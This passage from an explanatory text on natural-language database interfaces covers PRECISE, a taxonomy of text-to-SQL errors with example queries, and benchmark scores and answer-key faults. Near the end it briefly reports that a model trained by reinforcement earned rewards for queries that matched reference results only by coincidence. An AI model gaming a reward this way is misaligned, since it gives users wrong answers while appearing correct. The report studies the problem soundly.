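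PRECISE divides a database into relations (the tables), attributes (their columns) and values (the entries in the columns). It builds a lexicon of the words and phrases that can refer to each of these elements, using the names in the database and synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. A question word such as "what" also counts as a value, because it stands for the entry the user wants to know.

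Popescu and colleagues call a question semantically tractable if it contains a question word and the program can divide it into distinct words or phrases that meet these conditions:

- Every word belongs to exactly one phrase in the lexicon, apart from words like "the" that add nothing to the query.
- Each phrase matches a different element of the database.
- Each value has a column to itself. The question may leave the column unnamed, as "French restaurants" does with cuisine, but any column it names must go with a value.
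- Each table it names must contain a column or value that the question also mentions.
- Phrases that the program pairs up must also belong together grammatically, according to a parser.

Their main example is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" The database has one table, JOB, with columns for the job's description, the company and the computing platform. The lexicon gives "system" as a synonym for "platform". "HP" is ambiguous, because Hewlett-Packard is both a company and a maker of computing platforms:

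| Word | What it could match | What PRECISE chooses |
|---|---|---|
| what | an unknown description | an unknown description |
| HP | a company or a platform | a company |
| Unix | a platform | a platform |
| system | the platform column | the platform column |
| jobs | the JOB table | the JOB table |

PRECISE finds the right combination by treating the question as a maximum-flow problem, which means sending as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacities. The three value words, "what", "HP" and "Unix", each receive one unit of flow, which travels from the word to one of its possible values and then to that value's column. Each column can carry only one unit, so two values can't share a column.

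A unit can leave the network from the column in two ways. If a word in the question names the column, the unit can pass through that word to an exit for named columns. Otherwise it takes an exit for implicit columns. The first exit has a capacity of 1 because "system" is the only word that names a column. The second has a capacity of 2, the number of value words minus the number of column words.

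Suppose "HP" is a company. Its unit goes through the company column and leaves by the implicit exit, as does the unit for "what", which goes through the description column. The unit for "Unix" goes through the platform column and the word "system" to the named exit. All three units get through. Now suppose that "HP" is a platform. Its unit takes up the platform column, "Unix" has nowhere to go, and only two units get through. A valid reading has to use every value word, so PRECISE rejects this one. It then checks the grammar (for example, that "HP" goes with "jobs" and "Unix" with "system") and writes the query:

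```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Description
FROM JOB
WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix';
```

When more than one reading of a question passes PRECISE's checks and the resulting queries differ, PRECISE prompts the user to choose. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", for example, "systems analyst" could be a job title, or "systems" could be a field and "analyst" the title.

### What the theorem guarantees

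Popescu and colleagues proved that PRECISE is sound (it returns only valid readings) and complete (it returns all of them) for semantically tractable questions. Completeness matters as much as soundness, because a program that finds only one of two valid readings can't detect the ambiguity and so won't ask the user to clarify.

The proof takes the lexicon and the parser's output as given, so "valid" means valid relative to them. *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004), a later paper, calls the theorem "clearly an idealization". PRECISE will misinterpret a question that uses a term in a way inconsistent with the lexicon.

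In the first tests, which used several hundred questions for each of three databases, 97% of the questions about restaurants were tractable, as were 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about geography. PRECISE made no mistakes on the tractable questions. Its queries matched the ones an expert had written by hand. It returned the other questions for rephrasing. For example, it couldn't answer "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" wasn't in its lexicon. Microsoft's English Query, a commercial product, made many more errors on the same questions, partly because it ignored any part of a question that it couldn't parse.

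The later paper shows how much PRECISE's accuracy depended on its parser. On 448 questions about air travel, PRECISE with a standard parser produced the right query for only 61.9%. The parser, trained on newspaper text, treated "list" as a noun in requests like "List all flights" and attached "on Monday" to Chicago in "flights from Boston to Chicago on Monday". After the researchers retrained part of the parser on 150 questions and let PRECISE overrule attachments that made no sense in the database, the figure rose to 94.0%. Both figures count a question as correct if the right query was in the small set PRECISE returned, though it returned a single query 92.4% of the time.

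PRECISE's guarantee doesn't cover what a question leaves unstated. If its lexicon covered the shop's three tables, "northern" could match either the customer's region or the delivery region. But in "northern customers" the word belongs grammatically with "customers", and the delivery region is in the orders table, so PRECISE would reject the delivery region and avoid the 380 euro error. The manager didn't mention cancelled orders, however, so no word in her question corresponds to the status column. A query that includes cancelled orders would satisfy every condition, so PRECISE would return 350 euros and its guarantee would still hold.

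Minock and Everling (2015), in *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE*, make a similar point with a question about films. "What are the titles of films directed by George Lucas?" has exactly one valid reading, but a user who expects the answer to include Lucas's student films may be disappointed. They judged PRECISE's queries correct assuming that the user fully understands what the database covers, but users of such interfaces often don't.

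### The price of reliability

Minock and Everling rebuilt PRECISE from the published descriptions and tested it on the geography questions. They left out questions that needed superlatives, averages or negation, because the original papers explained little about how PRECISE handled them. Their version never returned a single wrong query, but it answered only 162 of the remaining 448 questions, or 36%. These are the reasons for the 286 refusals:

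| Reason for refusal | Questions |
|---|---|
| No question word | 94 |
| Several different readings | 89 |
| No one-to-one match between phrases and database elements | 45 |
| A match that broke one of the other conditions | 41 |
| A word missing from the lexicon | 17 |

The low score is partly an artefact of the reconstruction. Minock and Everling built another version after a long discussion with Popescu, and they describe it as performing much better, although they hadn't finished evaluating it. Many of the refusals also look fixable. A program could accept requests without a question word, and when a request has competing readings, it could paraphrase them and let the user pick one. The absence of wrong answers, which was the purpose of PRECISE, was the finding that held up best.

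The lexicon was harder to fix. In principle PRECISE could build one for any database, but Minock and Everling found the automatic method erratic. WordNet has 26 senses of the noun "point", and one of them has "state" as a synonym, so a column for a state's lowest point could match the word "state". They eventually added entries by hand. Some of the geography tables also didn't correspond to any real kind of thing, and many of the rejected questions involved one of those tables.

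Somebody had to teach each natural-language interface the vocabulary of each new database, whereas query languages came with the database and programmers could largely automate building forms. For the comparison with PRECISE, an undergraduate spent more than 15 hours per database customising English Query.

Natural-language interfaces brought users only a modest benefit. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, learned to use SQL, a graphical interface and a natural-language interface. People did about equally well with each on most queries, though the natural-language interface seemed better for combining data from many tables and for unfamiliar kinds of question. Forms and graphical interfaces showed users what they could ask, and answered any query a user could enter.

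In 1985 the research firm Ovum predicted that natural-language interfaces would be a standard option for database users by 1987. In 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues counted them as research or exotic systems, and IBM had withdrawn its product, LanguageAccess, in 1992. PRECISE didn't change this, and Minock and Everling found little or no follow-up to it in the twelve years after its publication.

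Language models removed most of the obstacles that had held these interfaces back. They accept almost any wording and can often work out what a column means from its name. But an agent built on a language model has no fixed lexicon and no provable rule for when to refuse, so researchers now have to add abstention separately. By default, the agent behaves more like PLANES, which found some interpretation for nearly everything its users typed.

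## Where does a question turn into the wrong query?

PLANES misread questions because its dictionary linked ordinary words to the wrong part of the database. Language models handle vocabulary far better, but they still have to choose columns, conditions and joins that a question doesn't specify. A query with one wrong choice usually still runs without an error.

Researchers call the task of turning an ordinary question into an SQL query text-to-SQL. Liu and colleagues built NL2SQL-BUGs to study its errors. It contains 2,018 questions from BIRD, each paired with a query from one of several text-to-SQL programs. Of these queries, 1,019 are right and 999 are wrong. Two doctoral students labelled the wrong ones independently and took their disagreements to a third expert. Their labels cover 31 types of error in nine categories:

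| Category | Types | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 3 | A wrong, unneeded or missing column |
| Table | 5 | A wrong, unneeded or missing table, or a wrong join |
| Value | 2 | A value the database doesn't hold, or one in the wrong format |
| Operator | 2 | "More than" for "at least", or "and" for "or" |
| Condition | 4 | A missing, wrong or unneeded condition, stated or implied |
| Function | 7 | Misuse of sums, averages, dates, rounding and similar operations |
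| Clause | 2 | Missing or unneeded grouping or sorting |
| Subquery | 3 | A missing or wrong query inside the query, or only part of the query needed |
| Other | 3 | Duplicate rows, reversed sorting, or a query beyond repair |

Column and table errors were the most common, followed by errors in conditions and values.

These categories follow the parts of an SQL query. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) uses a simpler division, taken from earlier work, that is more useful for understanding causes. In a logic error, the model uses the right tables and columns but combines them wrongly. In a schema error, it picks the wrong tables or columns. One query can contain both kinds of error.

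Most of the examples below use a small school database. The student table holds each student's id and name. The course table holds each course's id, name and department. The enrolment table has one row for each course a student takes. Each row holds its own id, the student's id, the course's id and the grade, which stays empty until the course ends.

### Errors in the logic

The simplest logic error is a missing or wrong condition. Suppose someone asks for the students' names and grades in the Database course, and the model writes this:

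```sql
SELECT s.name, e.grade
FROM student AS s
JOIN enrolment AS e ON e.student_id = s.id
JOIN course AS c ON c.id = e.course_id
WHERE c.department = 'Computing';
```

The query returns grades from every computing course. It needs the condition `c.name = 'Database'` instead. Liu and colleagues, whose example this adapts, would also add `e.grade IS NOT NULL` to leave out students without a grade yet. Like the rule about the shop's cancelled orders, that condition isn't in the question. A model can also add a condition nobody asked for, such as a minimum grade, which will make the result look tidier.

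Negation causes trouble because SQL checks conditions one row at a time. "Which students have not taken Physics?" might become:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT s.name
FROM student AS s
JOIN enrolment AS e ON e.student_id = s.id
JOIN course AS c ON c.id = e.course_id
WHERE c.name <> 'Physics';
```

This query finds students who have taken something other than Physics. A student who took both Physics and Chemistry appears because of the Chemistry row, and a student who has taken no courses is missing. The right query removes everyone who has taken Physics from the full list of students. SQL also has operators for combining lists, and a model can choose the wrong one. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the user wants students who have no friends. The query uses INTERSECT, which keeps what two lists share, instead of EXCEPT, which subtracts one from the other, so it returns the students who do have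 friends.

When a question asks for a count or a total, the model has to decide what to count. "How many students take courses in each department?" might become:

```sql
SELECT c.department, COUNT(*) AS students
FROM course AS c
JOIN enrolment AS e ON e.course_id = c.id
GROUP BY c.department;
```

The query counts enrolments, so a student who takes three courses in one department counts three times. It should have used `COUNT(DISTINCT e.student_id)`. The heading "students" makes the mistake harder to spot. For *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) spent about 840 person-hours classifying 4,602 wrong queries from four systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They found the same mistake in a chemistry database, where models counted rows when the question asked how many molecules had a triple bond. In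 another example, a query looks up the highest reading score in a full table of scores, then searches for it in a smaller set of schools. If the top school isn't in the smaller set, the query returns nothing.

Comparison errors are smaller but just as quiet. For "Which courses have at least 30 students?", a model might write:

```sql
SELECT course_id
FROM enrolment
GROUP BY course_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 30;
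```

The query leaves out a course with exactly 30 students. People also get boundary values wrong. One BIRD question defines a normal level of fibrinogen, a blood protein, as between 150 and 450 and asks about abnormal levels. The reference query, which an expert wrote as the right answer, counts 150 and 450 as abnormal.

SQL marks an empty cell with NULL, which follows its own rules. Take "Who got the lowest grade in course 7?":

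```sql
SELECT s.name
FROM student AS s
JOIN enrolment AS e ON e.student_id = s.id
WHERE e.course_id = 7
ORDER BY e.grade ASC
LIMIT 1;
```

SQLite, the database program that runs most text-to-SQL tests, sorts NULL, the marker for a missing value, before any number. A query that looks for the lowest grade by sorting in ascending order and taking the first row will therefore return a student who has no grade yet. NULL can also break a negation that looks correct. A query might select students whose number is NOT IN the list of Physics students. If one Physics enrolment lacks a student number, SQL can't rule out that any given student is on the list, so the query returns nobody.

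### Questions with more than one reading

The lowest-grade query also returns only one name when two students share the lowest grade, because it uses `LIMIT 1`. *TAHOE* (2026), which describes a method for learning from past text-to-SQL errors, uses a similar query as its example of an error that the database can't report. In that example, the user wanted to see ties. Another user might want only one name, and the wording of the question doesn't specify which.

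Sometimes a single word carries both readings. A question in Spider asks which countries have a greater surface area than any country in Europe. The reference query works like this:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM country
WHERE surface_area > (
  SELECT MIN(surface_area)
  FROM country
  WHERE continent = 'Europe'
);
```

This query returns every country larger than the smallest one in Europe. Liu and colleagues count it as an error and would replace MIN with MAX, so that a country has to be larger than every country in Europe. Their reading is more natural, but "any" allows both.

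This kind of ambiguity is common even in test questions that experts prepared. Spider 2.0, a newer and much harder test than Spider, originally had one reference query for each task. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), Spider 2.0's maintainers later found that many tasks have several valid queries that return different correct results, and they have kept updating the scoring to accept them. *BIRD-INTERACT* includes ambiguity on purpose. Each of its 600 tasks has an unclear request and a follow-up, and in one setting the model decides when to question a simulated user and when to explore the database. A model that never asks has to guess what the user meant, and better SQL skills won't make that guess much more reliable.

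### Errors in matching words to the database

A column can look right and mean something slightly different. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, describe a BIRD question that asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. In simplified form, the reference query is:

```sql
SELECT school
FROM special_schools
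ORDER BY "Enrollment (K-12)" DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The K stands for kindergarten, so the column includes children whom the question excludes. The mistake here was in the answer key, but a model that sees only the column's name can easily make the same one.

Joins depend on knowing which columns identify the same thing. In the school database, a model asked for students and their grades might write:

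```sql
SELECT s.name, e.grade
FROM student AS s
JOIN enrolment AS e ON s.id = e.id;
```

The student and enrolment tables both have a column called id that contains whole numbers, so a query that joins them on id matches plenty of rows. But it pairs student 12 with enrolment 12, which probably belongs to somebody else. Shen and colleagues found the same error in a database of trading cards, where a query matched a card's number with the number of a card set. Even when the columns are right, an ordinary join drops students who have no enrolments, so a request for all students, including those without courses, needs a LEFT JOIN, which keeps them.

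Some joins match too many rows. A bank's database in BIRD records a district for each client and each account, and one query joined clients to accounts by district. This pairs every client with every account in the same district, even though a separate table records who holds which account. A valid join can also repeat rows, as when the shop's agent counted order 3 once for each instalment.

Values cause errors when the database stores them in a form that differs from the user's words. The trading card database records whether players may use a card as "Legal", "Banned" or "Restricted". Asked how many entries are legal, a model might write:

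```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM legalities
WHERE status = 'legal';
```

The answer is 0 because the capital letter matters. Shen and colleagues found this lower-case value in a real query from one of their four systems.

Dates and numbers stored as text cause errors that are harder to notice, because the query often returns something plausible. Compared as text, a lap speed of 91.610 ranks above 257.320, since 9 comes after 2. A filter for courses that started after '01/01/23' accepts every date that begins with 2, including '2019-09-01'. Data in real databases is also often inconsistent, which is why the BIRD test keeps the original and often "dirty" values in its databases, according to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

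### Definitions that aren't in the database

Some questions use terms that the schema doesn't define at all. The BIRD website gives the example of a question about loans, for which the query has to include only accounts of one type:

```sql
SELECT account_id
FROM account
WHERE type = 'OWNER';
```

The rule that only owners qualify for loans is not in the database. BIRD supplies it as a hint with the question, but a company's employees seldom add such hints to their own questions.

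In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such rules matter. They collected 1,066 questions from one enterprise's logs, on subjects such as treasury, finance and human resources. For each question, experts wrote a reference query, a short note with the rules it required, and a longer document that contained those rules among other material. They judged that 96% of the questions required knowledge beyond the question and the schema.

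Liao and colleagues then compared Claude Code, an agent that can run its queries and revise them, with human experts on 212 of the questions. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the shares of queries that returned the same result as the reference query:

| Information supplied | Claude Code | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| The same, plus the long document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
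| The same, plus the short note instead | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The schema leaves out much of the information needed to write the query. Experts working from it alone failed on two thirds of the questions (top row), so a better model would fail on many of them too. Turning the rules into SQL is a separate problem. The notes gave the experts most of what they needed, but Claude Code still failed to turn the rules into correct SQL four times out of five (bottom row).

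Other models from the first half of 2026 did no better. On all 1,066 questions, Claude Code led seven models working without tools. It scored 6.8% with the schema alone, 15.9% with the documents and 21.4% with the notes. The reference queries are long, and on the 351 finance questions the systems scored close to zero whichever of these they were given. These results come from one enterprise, and other companies' questions may well be easier.

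### Which errors have become rarer

Shen and colleagues ran one of their systems, MAC-SQL, on BIRD with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4o. The rest of the system stayed the same, so the comparison shows what a better model changes. These are some of the types they counted:

| Type of error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or unneeded table | 87 | 10 |
| Column that belongs to a different table | 70 | 13 |
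| Value that can't occur in the column | 59 | 26 |
| Wrong condition | 64 | 42 |
| Wrong output columns or format | 115 | 84 |
| "Equals" where the query needs "is one of" | 15 | 22 |
| Sorting that puts empty values first | 2 | 5 |
| Query that needs a complete rewrite | 274 | 195 |
| All errors, including other types | 786 | 448 |

A better model gets more details of the query right, but unclear questions still cause mismatches. Errors in choosing tables fell by almost 90%, while wrong conditions fell by only a third and errors in the output by about a quarter. Two small groups of logic errors grew. Mismatches that came from unclear questions, such as whether to list ties, rose from 79 to 112, though the researchers didn't count these as errors.

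GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but more recent studies also find that the remaining difficulty is mostly about meaning. *PV-SQL* (2026) examined the failures of six models on BIRD and attributed 33.9% to putting the query together rather than to misunderstanding the question or the database. GPT-4o classified the failures, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. *MCI-SQL* (2026) traced each wrong query from its own system to the earliest step that went wrong. The largest share came from writing the query, mainly because the model misunderstood the business logic and used the wrong filters.

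Liao and colleagues classified 982 wrong queries written by Qwen 3.6 Max, another 2026 model. In 54.6% of them, the main error was a wrong filter, which could be a missing condition, an unneeded one, a wrong value or a condition on the wrong column. Another 14.4% covered the wrong range of data, such as the wrong reporting period or organisational unit, and 10.0% grouped or aggregated the data wrongly. The remaining 21.1% were mostly rarer types, such as bad joins and miscalculations. EntSQL has only 35 tables in 15 groups of databases, which makes choosing a table fairly easy, so these counts aren't cleanly comparable with the older ones. But wrong filters, the most common error here, also shrank slowly in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

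### Wrong queries that run

Newer models also write fewer queries that the database rejects. In pilot experiments for *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 3% of wrong queries raised an error. Liu and colleagues' finding that about 99% of CodeS's wrong queries were valid SQL was therefore not specific to that model.

Shen and colleagues counted 786 errors when MAC-SQL ran on GPT-3.5 and 448 when it ran on GPT-4o. Errors in SQL grammar and references to tables or columns that don't exist, which normally stop a query, fell from 96 (12% of the total) to 17 (4%). The remaining errors fell from 690 to 431. Users of the better model therefore receive fewer wrong answers, but a smaller share of the errors comes with a warning.

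When few wrong queries raise an error, a successful run is weak evidence that a query is correct. Suppose a system writes correct queries for 800 of 1,000 questions, and 3% of the 200 wrong queries raise an error. Then 994 queries run, and 800 of them are correct. Knowing that a query ran raises the chance that it is correct from 80% to about 80.5%.

How many errors stay silent depends partly on the database, and SQLite is unusually permissive. If a query tests whether a card's set equals a list of two sets, SQLite uses the first and ignores the second, whereas some other systems stop with an error. If a query puts quotation marks around a column name that doesn't exist, SQLite can treat the name as text and keep running. Shen and colleagues also found a query that looked for a column in the wrong table. SQLite instead used a column of the same name from an outer part of the query, which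 made the condition true for every row.

A low rate of rejected queries on SQLite doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere, because failures that stop a query remain more common where the database is less familiar to the model. SQL has many dialects, and a function that works in one may not exist in another. *PolySQL* (2026) tested 16 models on six dialects and found accuracy 10.1% lower on those that companies use than on SQLite. But only 7.7% of the errors it classified were in a dialect's grammar or functions. *UniQL* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's main kind of error varied with the database system, and in Drill, logic errors were the largest group.

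### Why company databases are harder

The databases in BIRD and Spider are small. *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* (2026) reports medians of four and eight tables for those it used, few enough to show the model the whole schema. It also used a company's data warehouse with 97 tables.

Spider 2.0 was an attempt to make the test more realistic. The *Spider 2.0* website, run by the research group behind the test, XLANG Lab, describes 632 problems from real business uses. The databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and answers can require over 100 lines of SQL. The best-known version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions about 152 databases. Those databases contain 7,860 tables, an average of about 52 each, and Jin and Zhu cite an average of 812 columns per database.

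Databases with more tables have more near-duplicates, and the schema contains little information to distinguish them. Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, report that only 5% of the tables in Spider 2.0-Snow have a description. Some databases also keep a separate table for each day, so a question about July may require 31 of them.

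A system that can't show the model the whole schema must first choose the relevant tables and columns, a step called schema linking. Leaving out something essential can cause a silent error, because the model will still build a query from what it has. Shen and colleagues found an example in CHESS, another system they studied. CHESS shortened the schema by removing some of the columns that link tables, so the model joined tables on unrelated columns. With GPT-3.5 on BIRD, CHESS made this error 58 times, compared with 6 for MAC-SQL. CHESS's developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

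Choosing each table separately can also miss a table the query needs. "Which students take Physics?" mentions students and a course, but the query also needs the enrolment table, which a program may leave out if it scores each table against the wording. *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* therefore scores whole sets of tables. If the student and course tables both look relevant, the enrolment table becomes more likely too, because it connects them. The method gives each possible set a probability, so later steps can detect when the choice is uncertain, which they couldn't do from a single list of tables.

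Agents can also explore the schema as they work. Varadharajan and colleagues' system browses a catalogue of tables, fetches the details of those that seem relevant, and looks for more if the database reports a missing table or column. Without this last step, accuracy on the researchers' own test fell by 8.5 percentage points. It fell by 15 points when the model was given only column names and types, without descriptions, sample values, permitted values or hints about joins. Like Kaplan's check on empty results, though, the search for more tables starts only when something visibly fails, so a plausible but wrong column won't trigger it.

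Their test, DevRev, contains 900 questions about the database of a company that makes software for customer support and product teams. Many cells in the database hold lists, such as a support ticket's links to other tickets, issues and planned improvements. To search a list, a query has to unfold it into one row per entry, and any sum over the unfolded rows counts a ticket with three links three times. Links of different kinds share the same list, so the query also has to pick out the right kind before following them.

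GPT-5.2 got 38.2% of these questions right when it wrote each query in one pass. Choosing the schema as described raised this to 46.6%, and adding a process for classifying and repairing errors raised it to 86.8%. That last gain suggests that many first attempts failed in ways that software could detect. So even a good model may make many detectable errors on unfamiliar and complicated data, and an agent that can fix them benefits greatly.

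### How well the best systems do

*Spider 2.0* (Lei et al., 2025) introduced the test with an agent that solved 21.3% of its tasks using o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The agent solved 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. By May 2026, according to Varadharajan and colleagues, the best system on Spider 2.0-Snow was Genloop Sentinel v2 Pro at 96.70%, followed by Native mini at 96.53%. These scores measure execution accuracy, the share of queries whose results match those of a reference query. On BIRD, Google Cloud reports 76.13% in an undated announcement for a single model without an agent's tools. BIRD's website lists a score of 92.96% for data engineers and database students.

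Spider 2.0-Snow scores depend on much more than the model. *ProSPy* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 at 10.55% in the basic agent that comes with the test and 51.01% in a more elaborate system called APEX-SQL. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reached 94.15% with Gemini 3 Pro by giving the model a semantic layer, a description of each database that people curated in advance and that includes knowledge about its subject not found in the tables. The paper contrasts this with 23% to 26% for the basic agent on the raw schemas, but acknowledges that the comparison measures the value of the whole system, since the basic agent never had that knowledge. The basic agent also used older models.

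Other reasons for caution are that the questions have stayed the same and the answer key contains errors. XLANG Lab published the expected answers in December 2024 so that teams could test their own systems. Even if nobody trained a model on the answers, developers have had a long time to adapt to the questions. Still, an improvement this large is hard to attribute to familiarity alone, and it shows that agents can handle very large schemas when developers prepare them well.

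Preparation for one kind of database may not transfer to another. Varadharajan and colleagues took three research systems whose best scores on Spider 2.0-Snow ranged from 63% to 73% and ran them on DevRev with GPT-5.2. They got between 27% and 37% right, while the researchers' own system got 91.7%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. To count as correct, a query had to pass automatic checks that the researchers' own system already used to revise its queries. One check rejects any query that searches text for approximate matches, even though such a search can be legitimate. A language model then judged the queries that passed. Still, the three systems clearly struggled with lists inside cells, which Spider 2.0-Snow hardly tests.

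EntSQL's best result with the long documents, 15.9%, comes from the same year as the 96.70% on Spider 2.0-Snow. The gap has no single explanation, because the two tests differ in many ways, including query length and the models involved. But a company whose rules are scattered through long documents should expect a result closer to EntSQL's when it connects an agent to its own data. It will probably have to write those rules down for the agent before it can hope for scores near the top of the Spider 2.0 table.

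## How far can the accuracy scores be trusted?

The scores near 97% on Spider 2.0-Snow measure how often a system's results matched the expected ones. This differs from how often its queries were correct, because wrong queries sometimes return the expected result and the expected result is sometimes wrong.

To measure execution accuracy, a scoring program runs the system's query and the expert's reference query on the same test database and checks whether the results match. BIRD compares the results as sets of rows, so row order and repeated rows don't matter.

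Comparing results is fairer than comparing queries, because the same request can be written many ways in SQL. Spider's official scoring used to compare queries clause by clause. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) checked that method on 21 systems in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* and found that it rejected correct queries at a rate of 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case.

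But matching results can mislead too. Suppose someone asks the school database "Which courses have at least 30 students?":

| The reference query finds | The system's query finds | Test data | Score | Is the system right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses with 30 or more | Courses with more than 30 | Courses of 45, 31 and 12 | Correct | No |
| Courses with more than 30, by mistake | Courses with 30 or more | Courses of 45, 30 and 12 | Wrong | Yes |
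| Courses that 30 or more have ever taken | Courses that 30 or more are taking now | One course: 45 ever, 20 now | Wrong | On one reading |

### Right by coincidence

The wrong query in the top row passes because no course in the test data has exactly 30 students. Jin and Zhu found a real case in a BIRD question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which works as long as every lap takes less than ten minutes. They added a lap of 11:00.365, which comes before a two-minute lap when sorted as text, so that queries with this fault would fail. After they changed the data for six of the 100 questions in their sample, 11 of the 16 systems they tested scored lower, by one to three points.

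Zhong and colleagues automated this idea by testing each query on several databases. They made variants of each reference query, each with one change, such as "more than 34" for "at least 34". Then they generated databases of random data, mixed in values from the query and close neighbours (here 34 and 35), and kept a small set of databases on which the variants and the reference gave different results. A single database failed to expose 5% of the variants, but 1,000 random ones exposed more than 99%. Some of the remaining variants were equivalent to the reference. For example, "count above 1" and "count other than 1" select the same groups, because no group has a count of zero.

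A formal check goes further and searches for a database on which two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) limits each table to a few rows and treats every cell as an unknown. A solver then searches for values that make the results differ. If one query selects numbers above 1 and the other selects numbers above 2, the solver finds a table with a single row containing 2. If the solver finds nothing, the checker allows another row and tries again, up to five rows. When the solver finds a database, the checker runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

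The limit on rows is necessary because no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) warns that a finite search guarantees nothing beyond its limits, even when it uses a solver. The checker also can't handle every query. It covered at least 93% of the pairs that had passed on BIRD, but only 51% to 61% of those on a set of Spider 2.0 questions.

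Klopfenstein and colleagues applied the check to ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD's development set, the public part that researchers use for testing. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%, and to 57.8% when the researchers also tested it on the databases they had found for the other systems. In all, 207 of its passing queries returned a different result from the reference query on at least one database.

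Only some of the 207 mismatches are likely to be real errors. When the researchers inspected 50 such mismatches by hand, the system's query was wrong in 26% and the question was ambiguous in another 10%. In most of the rest, the reference was wrong. If that small sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 were real errors, which would lower the score by 3.5 points instead of 13.5.

One faulty reference was for a question about patients with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal levels as "-" or "+-", and the expert wrote:

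```sql
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the condition excludes only one of the two normal results, '-'. The correct condition is `rnp NOT IN ('-', '+-')`. Both versions return the same patient's birthday on the test database, so the usual scoring did not detect the difference. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to the expert's.

Coincidental matches cause more trouble when developers use them to train a model. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained a model by rewarding it whenever its query returned the reference result. The formal checker that SpotIt is built on found that 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference query, and the rate didn't fall as the model improved. In one case, the model averaged item prices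 instead of order totals, and earned the reward because each of that customer's orders had only one item. The 32.8% may overstate the problem, because a checker can find differences on data that would never occur in practice.

### Errors in the reference answers

A stricter comparison can't correct a faulty reference, and it makes a correct query more likely to fail. Jin, Zhu and two colleagues therefore audited the references in a study published in January 2026. First, an AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 model investigated each question by querying the database, and wrote a report on any fault it suspected. Two of the researchers then independently checked every question it flagged, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. Finally, they looked for the same kinds of fault in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also included errors that an earlier team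 had found.

They found faults in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the development set, or 52.8%. For Spider 2.0-Snow they could check only the 121 questions, out of 547, whose reference queries were public. Of these, 76 were faulty, or 62.8%. They sorted the faults into four kinds, and one question can have several:

| Kind of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
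|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't fit the wording | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | The query finds people who edited a post instead of its owner |
| The specialist knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | The query leaves out racing drivers who finished a lap behind the leader |
| The question or the required output is unclear | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

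Some of the faulty answers were far off. One BIRD question asks what percentage of trading cards without a power value are in French. The reference query joins the cards to a table with a row for each translation and divides the number of French rows by the total number of rows. This gives 13%, but 48% of the cards have a French version. It is the same kind of mistake as the shop's 500 euro total, which counted an order once for each payment.

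To see how such faults affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew a separate random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's full development set of 1,534. They corrected 48 of them, changing the query in 41 cases and the question in 19, with some overlap. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 19. These are some of the largest changes in rank:

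| System | Original score | Fully corrected | Only the queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) | 69% |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) | 71% |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 81% (joint 1st) | 75% |
| CHESS | 62% (joint 7th) | 81% (joint 1st) | 80% |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) | 70% |

With 100 questions, each is worth one point, and many systems were only a point or two apart, so changes in rank look bigger than they are. But CHESS gained 19 points, which is too many to dismiss. Correcting the reference query alone turned 12 of its failures into passes, and in five of those the expert's query had counted duplicates because it left out DISTINCT.

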